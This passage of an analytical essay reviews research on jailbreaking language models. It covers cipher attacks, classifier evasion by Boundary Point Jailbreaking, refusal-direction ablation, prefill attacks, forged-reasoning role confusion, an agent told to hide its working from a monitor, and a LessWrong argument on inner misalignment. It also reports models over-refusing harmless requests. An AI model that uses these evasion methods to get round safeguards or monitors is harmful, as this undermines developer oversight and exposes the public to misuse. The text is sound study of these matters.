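Attacks that succeeded more often did not reliably preserve more of the model's accuracy. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got answers to more than 99% of the criminal-sounding problems, while the accuracy loss across the attacks reached 26%. In one such problem, about earnings from a series of shipments, a model gave the correct answer, 20, to the harmless version, but when jailbroken it worked through the criminal-sounding version in detail and answered 7.

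PAIR was also among the best attacks on StrongREJECT, despite its poor record in mathematics. This is perhaps partly because StrongREJECT's questions were easy and its judge rewarded detail and plausibility, whereas an arithmetic problem has one right answer and any mistake in the working can make the result wrong. If so, the jailbreak tax may barely affect an attacker who wants a hateful leaflet but greatly hinder one who needs every step of a long technical procedure to be right.

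### Stronger models lose less

Developers could take some comfort if jailbreaks always damaged answers this badly. Nikolić and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and saw no sign that jailbreaks damaged the larger models' answers less. But *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) suggested that attacks using ciphers and rare languages might become a greater threat as models got better at reading them.

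This seems to have happened with ciphers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of harmless but difficult questions, mostly in biology. They phrased each question in ten ways and kept the best result, as an attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

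| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Opus 4.6 with long reasoning, normal → jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biosecurity-related facts (WMDP) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

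Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning problems, which are long and take many steps. Its loss on the other four sets averages about 3.5%. The remaining accuracy matters more to an attacker than the percentage lost, and on the graduate-level questions the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did without a jailbreak (83.3%).

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and much of the improvement came from better decoding. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues read, accuracy closely tracked whether the model had decoded the question correctly, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The disagreement with the 2025 result is therefore smaller than it looks. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and left out attacks like PAIR, which had degraded answers the most in the earlier experiments. Neither group tested whether PAIR still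 degrades the answers of a 2026 model.

The loss may also be larger when a model works as an agent. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. The model had to use tools and delegate to other copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%. Five of them used ciphers and required the agent to keep all its working in cipher to hide it from a monitor, but it often wrote in plain English instead. A real monitor might have caught this, and a more skilled attacker might have found a disguise that lowered the score less. The 40% is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve.

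Anthropic staff produced all of these results by testing their own company's models, using harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. But the finding is unwelcome to Anthropic, which makes it somewhat more credible, and the researchers recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make answers worse when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for questions with short answers. For long technical work, the loss of quality may still offer some protection, though less with each generation of models.

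### How far one success refutes control

No number of failed attacks can prove that *b*(*x*) is low on every input an opponent might find. A single successful attack disproves it, but only for the version of the system that was attacked and for opponents who can put in as much effort as that attacker did.

The average jailbreak is a poor guide here, because an attacker can choose which method to use. Most of the methods that Souly and colleagues tried did badly on their own, but when they took the best method for each request, the scores rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on all three models. They also found that machine-generated strings that worked on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did not work on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and guessed that developers had trained the newer models against them. Such training lowers *b* on the inputs it covers, but it gives the developer control only if attackers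 have no other method left, and in 2024 they still had many.

The 2026 experiment also tested its 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's current classifiers, and most could not get past them. Some complex ciphers got through between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that misleads the classifier when placed in front of a request, evaded the classifiers often and did very little damage to the answers. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the harmless questions by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the answers to the harmful requests were correct, so they showed evasion and retained ability on separate sets of questions. Still, someone who can run this search can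 apparently achieve both, and Anthropic did not control those versions of its system against such a person.

Developers sometimes choose not to prevent a behaviour, so a jailbreak that produces it does not by itself show that they cannot reliably prevent it. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes how researchers at the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by saying that they were testing its defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. According to the article, this was because closing it might stop hackers but would also stop companies from checking their own networks.

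In the LayerX case *b* is high because the developer wants honest testers to get an answer. A critic can fairly reply that criminals get one too. When an honest tester and a criminal send the same words, no filter based only on the words can answer one and refuse the other. The developer could refuse both, or check who its customers are before giving them access, but it can't tell the two apart from the conversation. This is a real limit on its control, but it is different from being unable to make the model refuse.

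### Blocking a capability or removing it

Refusal training and classifiers block a capability that the model still has, so the developer must keep *b* low on every input that anyone might try. If the model lacked the capability, an attacker who overcame the refusal would get only confident nonsense. Researchers have tried to produce models that lack dangerous capabilities by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or by training a finished model to lose what it has learned from such material, which is called unlearning.

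Filtering the training data worked well in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents. The stricter filter removed all of these, between 8% and 9% of the total, while the milder one used a small classifier to keep some of them in the later part of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. When the models judged each possible answer separately, without seeing the options side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

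The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden subjects. It failed quickly even under further training on harmless Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

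Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data rather than whole documents. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few for any dangerous ability worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. After filtering, that model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse in biology, and the researchers detected no loss in more distant subjects.

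Unlearning was easier to reverse than filtering the training data. Rathi and Radford tested one of the strongest unlearning methods by measuring how much medical text it took to retrain a model to match an unfiltered one. The largest model needed one-thirteenth as much text after unlearning as it did when medical words had been removed from its training data, and the gap was wider for larger models. This suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge that further training can quickly restore, whereas a filtered model has to learn much of it for the first time.

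Filtering out a model's medical knowledge can make it better at recognising and refusing medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with Rathi and Radford's most thorough filter refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. But filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily allow questions about neurology and refuse those about infectious disease.

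An attacker can get around filtering by supplying the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage. The researchers point out that someone who can already find the right passage may not gain much from having a model read it. That is more reassuring when the attacker needs a single fact than when he has the papers for a long project but cannot put them together.

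These experiments used models far smaller than the commercial ones that people jailbreak, and they tested knowledge of facts rather than the ability to carry out an attack. They also covered subjects that a filter can separate fairly cleanly from the rest of what a model needs. Computer security is probably harder to separate. Finding a flaw in a program to exploit it takes largely the same skill as finding it to repair it, and both draw on general programming. A developer that filtered out enough material to make its model useless to hackers might well lose the model's value for programmers.

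If a jailbroken model answers correctly, its developer did not remove the capability, but the answer doesn't show why. The developer may have filtered the training data and missed something, never tried to remove the capability, or decided that customers needed the knowledge. Outsiders can rarely tell which. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

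### When the developer publishes the weights

On a hosted service, the opponent chooses *x* but the developer sets *b*. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also change *b* and doesn't face classifiers or account bans, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

The remaining protections have become easy to remove. According to O'Brien and colleagues, at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undid the techniques that existed in 2025 for making a model resist tampering. The Star reports that a newer tool removes a published model's refusals with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone". He sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to stress the danger, but the research is consistent with his claim.

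When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up most of its safeguards and can predict that users will remove the rest, so a bypass of that model is weak evidence about the developer's skill at building safeguards. People who object to the result have a stronger case against the decision to publish, or against publishing without first filtering the training data, since filtering is the main protection that stays with the model after release. The bypass is still good evidence of capability. If the model answers a dangerous question correctly without its safeguards, the knowledge was in the released weights, unless whoever removed the safeguards also trained the model on the answer.

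Models with published weights also limit how much misuse a company can prevent by controlling its hosted model. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that these models were six to twelve months behind the best closed models. If that still holds, a company may keep a dangerous capability from criminals for only about a year, even if nobody ever jailbreaks its service.

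## Do developers understand why jailbreaks work?

Someone can use a ready-made tool to remove a published model's refusals without knowing how refusals work, while the model's developer may know in detail. The outcome of an attack is therefore weak evidence of who understands the system.

"Understanding" also covers several abilities, and a developer can have some without the others. With *b*(*x*) again standing for the probability that an input *x* brings out the forbidden behaviour, it helps to separate four grades:

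- Explaining an attack afterwards means saying why *b* was high on an input that has already worked.
- Predicting new attacks means estimating *b* on a new kind of input before anyone has tried it.
- Changing the model with a foreseen effect means altering it and saying in advance how *b* will move.
- Bounding the worst case means showing that *b* stays below some limit on every input that an opponent could find.

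Much of the research on these questions comes from universities and independent researchers, who mostly study models with published weights because they can examine the internals of those models. This research shows what a developer could learn from the open literature, but a given company may have known more or less than that when it released a product.

### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

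In July 2023, after users had been sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks for half a year, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

One reason jailbreaks work is what researchers have called competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For instance, the prompt may set innocent-looking style rules that leave little room for a refusal. Training in following instructions favours obeying those rules. Once an answer has begun in a willing tone, a sudden refusal would also be very unlike the text in the model's pre-training data.

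The other reason was mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers an enormous range of text, while safety training covers a much smaller and more conventional set of requests. The model therefore picks up some skills, such as reading Base64 (a common way of encoding data as letters and digits), but has probably never been trained to refuse requests that use them.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new attacks. They tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and labelled the answers by hand. The 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing, so the companies had already worked on refusing requests like them. The best combinations of simple attacks worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. On each model, at least one method worked for every request. On 317 further requests, which the researchers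 did not look at until they had collected the answers, the best rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude.

The control experiments are better evidence of understanding than these high success rates. An attack that told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a willing phrase worked for 22% of the requests, but for only 6% when the phrase was a plain greeting. An attack that told it to avoid the usual language of refusal worked for 25%, but for none when the researchers reversed the rules. The attacks' success evidently depended largely on the features that the explanation identified.

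GPT-3.5 Turbo could seldom decode Base64, so the encoding was nearly useless against it, but GPT-4 could decode it and answered 34% of the harmful requests. Wei and colleagues' explanation led them to expect that larger models would keep acquiring skills that safety training had missed, and they guessed that GPT-5 might follow a cipher that GPT-4 could not. In the 2026 tests on Claude models, the stronger models decoded more ciphers and gave better answers through them, which fits this forecast well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims further support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques.

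The two ideas are broad enough to explain almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. A popular role-play prompt worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests and on Claude v1.3 for none. Competing objectives can account for GPT-4's answers, but that idea gives no reason to expect Claude to behave differently. The difference probably arose because Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role-play, so explaining it requires knowledge of one company's training data. Wei and colleagues said they had only indirect confirmation of their hypotheses because the models were proprietary. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis and described the specific reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

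### A direction for refusal

Researchers next looked inside the models. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network updates. One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a consistent difference between two groups of points as a direction in that space.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions with those on 128 harmless ones. From the resulting differences, they chose the one that most affected refusals on a small separate set of instructions, and used it as a direction in the model's activations. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful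 requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a version of Google's Gemma refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

This is a causal test, because raising or lowering one quantity raised or lowered refusals. The effect was also fairly narrow. After the researchers built the change into the models' weights, most of the models scored about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, though they did consistently worse on a test of resisting common falsehoods.

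With the refusal direction removed, three Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80% of harmful requests when they had no system prompt, but with only 4% to 23% when they had Meta's standard one. Adding a system prompt made much less difference to three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the contrast. They could make the models refuse more or less often without knowing everything that affected refusals.

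They also traced one attack through the smallest Qwen model, adding one string, found by automated search, to 128 harmful requests. Activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left them high. The eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that normally contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This explanation is much more detailed than "competing objectives", but it covers only one string on one small model. The researchers were also unsure whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name.

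*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two 2025 studies that revised this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and concluded that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful even though it no longer refuses. That separation may reconcile two earlier findings that seemed to conflict. Arditi and colleagues found that their string suppressed the refusal direction, whereas an earlier group had reported that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

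*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each set had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. The single direction seems to remain a useful tool for studying and controlling refusal, but not a full description of it. Researchers still use it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, extracted a refusal direction at each layer of two newer models with 8 billion parameters, and checked its effect by adding and removing it.

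### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They took harmful answers and, at each point in the text, compared the next-token predictions of a safety-trained model with those of the same model without safety training. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

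The safety-trained Llama 2 began its response with one of two stock refusals on 96% of 330 harmful requests. When researchers made the version without safety training begin with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to as little as 2%. People who refuse something in one sentence seldom provide it in the next, and a model learns this pattern in pre-training. Safety training can therefore produce good results by making the model likely to open with a refusal and changing little else.

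Let *h*₁ be the first token of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x*. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by changing only the probability of its first token. The answer then never appears in normal use, but if an attacker gets the model past that token, the model is certain to complete the answer. Standard training does little to correct this. People who write example answers for training do not write ones that start helping a burglar and then stop. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so there is little to penalise.

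If this explanation is right, attacks that control the opening of an answer should work well, and they did. As the researchers supplied more of the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. The explanation would also account for why Llama 2 eventually complies when someone repeats the same plain request a hundred times, since each attempt samples a new opening and one compliant opening may be enough.

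Qi and colleagues then used the explanation to design a fix. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and included ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The success rate of attacks that supplied the opening of the answer fell from between 42% and 57% to between 3% and 5%. For attacks that relied on varied random sampling, it fell from 55% to 11% on one set of requests and from 84% to 1% on another. The model remained about as useful by a standard measure.

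A second repair is meant to protect a hosted model when customers train it further. Six steps of training on harmful examples had raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%, and had changed the first few tokens of its answers the most. The researchers therefore designed a training method that limits changes to those tokens. After the same kind of attack, the rate was 4.6% with this method and 89% without it. The method works only where the developer runs the training.

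These two repairs are the best evidence that anyone can change how a model responds to jailbreaks and predict the result, but the explanation behind them leaves a good deal unaccounted for. Attack strings found by automated search are also usually designed to make the model begin its reply by complying, so deeper training should have stopped most of them. Their success rates fell from 37% to 18% on one set of requests and from 66% to 19% on the other.

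Later research has confirmed that safety training can affect more of an answer than its opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training and suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as a standard method did, including well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualified the word "shallow" by finding that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer goes on, although the signal shows up mainly when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn. Perhaps standard safety training leaves a model able to recognize harm throughout an answer, but firmly links that recognition to refusal only at the start.

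### Different attacks, different routes

If all jailbreaks worked through the same internal mechanism, a detector trained on some kinds of attack should also work on the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They collected 10,800 attempts made with 35 attack methods, ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. They then trained probes, small programs that use the activations to predict whether an attempt will succeed.

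Probes trained on examples of every attack method were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for random guessing. Kirch and colleagues then trained new probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one method each time. Accuracy on the omitted method was often below 50%. Because this is worse than chance, it suggests that some patterns that accompany success under one attack accompany failure under another. The probes did better on only one model, from the French company Mistral, which had little safety training.

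The good results on familiar methods may make the probes look a little better than they are. Success rates varied widely between methods. On the Mistral model, the typical method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one over 90%. A probe could therefore do fairly well by identifying the method and relying on its usual success rate, which wouldn't help with a method that wasn't in the probe's training data.

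Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. This is compatible with a shared refusal direction, because several features could affect the same direction, and a probe that detects one of them would miss the others. The probes did identify features that influence whether an attack succeeds. Using them to adjust the activations nearly doubled the rate of successful attacks, and adjusting the other way protected the models about as well as extra safety training. But probes trained on old attacks performed poorly on new ones.

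The models were small and the probes were simple, so a better method might reveal a pattern common to all the attacks. Until one does, developers have little reason to assume that explaining known attacks will let them predict new ones.

### Mistaking who is speaking

A newer explanation makes somewhat better predictions, but over a narrower range of cases. A chat system marks each stretch of text with a role, such as system prompt, user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. For example, a model should follow its user's instructions but treat a web page fetched by a tool only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the role of a text mostly from its style rather than from the markers.

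They first placed the same passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles and trained probes to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the wording was identical in every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening on an open OpenAI model. On average, the probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being its own reasoning when the text was correctly marked, and 83% when all the markers were removed. The figure was 85% again when the researchers marked the whole conversation as coming from the user, so the style of the reasoning had overridden the markers.

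If this is right, outside text written in the style of a model's private reasoning should gain the trust the model gives to that reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack that uses such text. On six OpenAI models from 2025, plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks worked between 0% and 4% of the time. The new attack worked more than 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. Whether the forged reasoning made sense hardly mattered, as a justification that depended on the user wearing a green shirt did about as well as a plausible one. When the researchers kept the argument but changed its style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

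The researchers also used probes to measure confusion in 1,000 ordinary injection attempts, in which text was planted to get an agent to leak private data. They took the measurement before the model produced any tokens. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when measured confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

The theory impressively predicted a kind of attack that should work even against models with excellent test scores, and it did work. But the prediction came from outsiders, and we can't tell from the success rates whether OpenAI failed to foresee the attack or foresaw something like it and failed to stop it. The explanation also covers only attacks that imitate a more trusted speaker, and Ye and colleagues point out that jailbreaking is broader than that.

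Set against the four grades, the explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation | Explains attacks afterwards | Predicts new attacks | Foreseen change to the model | Bounds the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation (Wei and colleagues) | Yes, in broad terms | Partly: attacks designed from it worked, but it cannot say which will fail | No repair tested | No |
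| A refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | In detail, for one string on one model | Little | Yes, in 13 open models, with some surprises | No |
| Shallow safety training (Qi and colleagues) | Yes, for several kinds | Partly, for attacks on the opening | Yes, though less against machine-searched strings | No |
| Different internal features (Kirch and colleagues) | Partly | Often worse than chance on unfamiliar kinds | Yes, in five small models | No |
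| Role confusion (Ye and colleagues) | Yes, for attacks that imitate a role | Yes, within that family | Tested by changing the input rather than the model | No |

### A theorem about the worst case

The last column matters most to anyone who fears a single catastrophic failure. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) addresses it mathematically, proving that, under certain assumptions, an attacker's prompt can always undo a model's good behaviour.

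They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some type of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it might write. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The model's probabilities for text are a mixture, P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊, of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊. The weight *α* may be tiny but must be above zero.
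2. After any prompt whatever, the average score of the bad component is at most *γ*, where *γ* is negative and no lower than −1.
3. The components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence supplies on average more than a fixed amount *β* of evidence that it came from P₋ rather than P₊, however long the text already is.

The theorem then says that for any *ε* above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, and that the prompt needs a length, in sentences, of only

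(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

The proof relies on Bayesian updating. A prompt that the bad component would be much more likely to write shifts the mixture towards that component. Each typical sentence multiplies the bad component's odds by roughly *e*^*β*, so after *n* sentences they have grown from about *α* to about *α* × *e*^(*βn*). If log 1/*α* is 20 (a weight of about two in a billion for the bad component), *β* is 10 and *ε* is 0.01, the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would raise the formula's result by less than one sentence. These values of *α* and *β* fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models on traits such as agreeableness.

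This does not prove that a suitable prompt can make any model almost certain to show any behavior it already had some chance of showing. The paper is easy to misread this way because an informal passage before the theorem refers to an average "very close to -1". A commenter in a 2026 online debate about jailbreaks made this mistake and withdrew the claim after rereading the paper.

The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's average score to about *γ* or lower, and *γ* depends on how bad the bad component is. If every sentence scores either −1 or +1 and *γ* is −0.2, the theorem guarantees only that about 60% or more of the sentences will be bad. It guarantees near-certain bad behavior only if *γ* is close to −1, which means that the model contains a component that behaves badly almost all the time, whatever text comes before.

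A model can have some chance of behaving badly without having such a component. For example, a model that produces an insult once in a million sentences and always apologises in the next one may have no component that stays insulting after every prompt. Experiments are needed to test whether a real model meets the theory's assumptions, but nobody can simply extract its bad component to check. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to express the negative side of traits such as agreeableness. When they gave the original model prompts drawn from the copy, it turned negative after roughly three sentences. This supports the theory for mild traits in one family of models, but opinions about agreeableness are very different from long technical instructions that have to be correct.

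The theorem also covers only the next sentence from a model with fixed weights. Wolf and colleagues extended it to models with a protective system prompt, which an attacker can overcome with a longer prompt, and to systems that generate several answers and pick the best. The theorem does not cover a separate classifier that can block every answer. A dangerous input may also exist but be hard to find, just as a password-protected system always has an input that opens it but is secure if that input is hard enough to guess.

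If the theorem's assumptions hold, *b* must be fairly high on at least one input. A developer who wants reassurance about the worst case would need a proof that *b* stays low on every input.

### Understood but not fixed, fixed but not understood

Even a good understanding of jailbreaks might not stop them. Programs that label photographs have a similar, older problem. Researchers have known for over a decade how to make such a program label a panda as a gibbon by changing the pixels so slightly that people see no difference. They calculate which tiny change to each pixel most favours the wrong label, and the changes add up across the picture. Training on altered images makes the attack harder but usually makes the program less accurate on ordinary ones. Some methods can even prove that no change below a certain size will alter a label, yet ordinary image classifiers remain easy to fool.

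The parallel is imperfect. As Wei and colleagues point out, an adversarial image causes an error, whereas a jailbreak brings out something the model can do, often through a prompt that makes sense to a human reader. The proofs for images also do not carry over easily to text, because "a small change" has a clear meaning for pixels but not for words. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing.

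Wei and colleagues explained in 2023 why encoded requests get past safety training. In the 2026 tests on Claude models, some complex ciphers still evaded Anthropic's classifiers more than half the time. Since the general cause had already been explained, not knowing it can hardly have been the main obstacle. Covering every encoding a capable model can read is hard, and a filter that blocked everything unusual would also block a lot of legitimate work.

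Developers can also stop an attack without understanding why it works. A classifier trained on a few thousand examples of the attack may be enough. Anthropic likewise responded to the 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 by adding a classifier, and outsiders can infer very little from that about how well it understood the weakness.

Claude v1.3 is the clearest early case of a fix this narrow. Every role-play attack in the 2023 tests failed on it completely, including ones that worked about half the time or more on GPT-4. But it also refused a harmless request presented as one of these role-plays, so it had apparently learned to refuse a style of prompt rather than to recognise harm. Other methods still worked, and at least one of them succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

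Ye and colleagues draw a similar distinction for prompt injection. A model can resist a planted command because it recognises that the text came from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Only recognising the source protects it against new wording. They cite experiments in which human testers almost always got past models with near-perfect benchmark scores, which suggests that current defences depend heavily on resemblance to known attacks.

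### What a jailbreak tests, and a better test

A jailbreak directly tests only whether a developer can guarantee a limit on how badly its model will behave. Few developers claim they can, so most jailbreaks show that a developer lacks an ability it never claimed to have.

A jailbreak doesn't test whether the developer can explain the attack. The developer may have no idea why it worked, or may be able to explain it accurately soon afterwards. A jailbreak also doesn't test whether the developer can predict the effects of its own changes to the model, unless it had just made a change and said what that change would achieve. If a developer announces that new training will stop role-play attacks but not encoded ones, and an encoded attack then succeeds, the jailbreak is evidence that the developer understands its system fairly well.

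Public jailbreaks are also a biased sample. When developers foresee an attack and can easily prevent it, they usually do so before release, and nobody outside hears of it. The jailbreaks that become public are those developers missed, could not stop or decided to tolerate. Counting them therefore makes developers look more ignorant than they are, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

Asking developers for predictions would avoid much of this. Before a release, the developer could write down how likely each of several unfamiliar kinds of attack is to work on the finished model. Outside testers would choose the kinds, as Kirch and colleagues did when they withheld one method at a time, and the developer would not be allowed to patch the model between the forecast and the tests. The forecasts would have to cover attacks that fail as well as those that succeed, because an explanation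 that fits every success but doesn't account for failures is not very useful.

The score would be the average squared difference between each forecast and the result, counting a successful attack as 1 and a failed one as 0, so lower is better. If one attack in ten works, a forecaster who always says 10% will score 0.09. A developer that can't beat this score knows how often attacks work but not which ones. Without some understanding of what makes the model refuse, a developer would struggle to score much lower on kinds of attack its staff had never seen.

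Good forecasts of which jailbreaks will work would show that the developer knew where its system was weak before an attacker found out. They would not prove that anyone had the right theory, because experienced testers might forecast well by instinct, without being able to say what happens inside the model.

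## Is a jailbroken model misaligned?

A developer could predict every attack correctly and still have built a misaligned model, one that pursues something the developer never intended. The claim that jailbreaks reveal misalignment is the most serious of the five, because a misaligned model could do harm when nobody is attacking it. It is also hard to test, because a jailbreak shows what a model did but not why.

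### The case for inner misalignment

The fullest case is *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026. It responds to an optimistic view associated with Pope and Belrose, among others. On this view, moral rules are so common in human writing that any capable learner will pick them up, which should make alignment fairly easy, and easier still as models improve.

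If a developer rewards the wrong thing, such as flattery when it wanted honesty, researchers call the result outer misalignment. Inner misalignment occurs when the developer rewards the right thing but the model learns to pursue something else that happened to earn the same rewards. Nobody may notice until conditions change. If the model then stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, a robot might learn to fetch a coffee cup in a kitchen where the cup is always red. In a new kitchen with a blue cup and a red bowl, it skilfully brings the bowl, because it has learned to fetch red things. If it had dropped the cup, the problem would have been a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

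The LessWrong post considers only obviously harmful requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe or help with hacking a hospital. The rule against helping with obvious serious harm is simple. A model that has read much of the internet can work out that people would disapprove, and apparently it can still do so while jailbroken. Nobody who rated answers for an AI company rewarded a nerve agent recipe, so outer misalignment is not the cause. Companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to fix the problem. Yet users have got past refusals by putting a request into the past tense, translating it into Zulu or placing it inside a data file. Anyone who understood the rule would see that it still applied. The post concludes that the models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produced the right refusals in training but the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

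This is a fairly good reply to the optimists. If models absorbed human values by default, a ban on helping with mass murder should have been among the easiest to absorb, yet getting models to follow it has taken years of repairs. The author reasonably adds that a complete fix now would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because it would have taken many attempts rather than one.

The inference to inner misalignment is weaker. The robot with the bowl pursues red things, but it is hard to say what goal a chatbot pursues when it answers a question in Zulu that it refuses in English. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation explains the same failure without any rival goal, since safety training covered English and mostly missed Zulu. Describing the gap as a goal of refusing only what resembles the training examples would make every incomplete rule count as a goal. The author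 replies in a footnote that a mere robustness failure would not fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether models do know the rule while breaking it, and on what that would mean, but the post contains no experiment on either point.

### Misaligned with whom?

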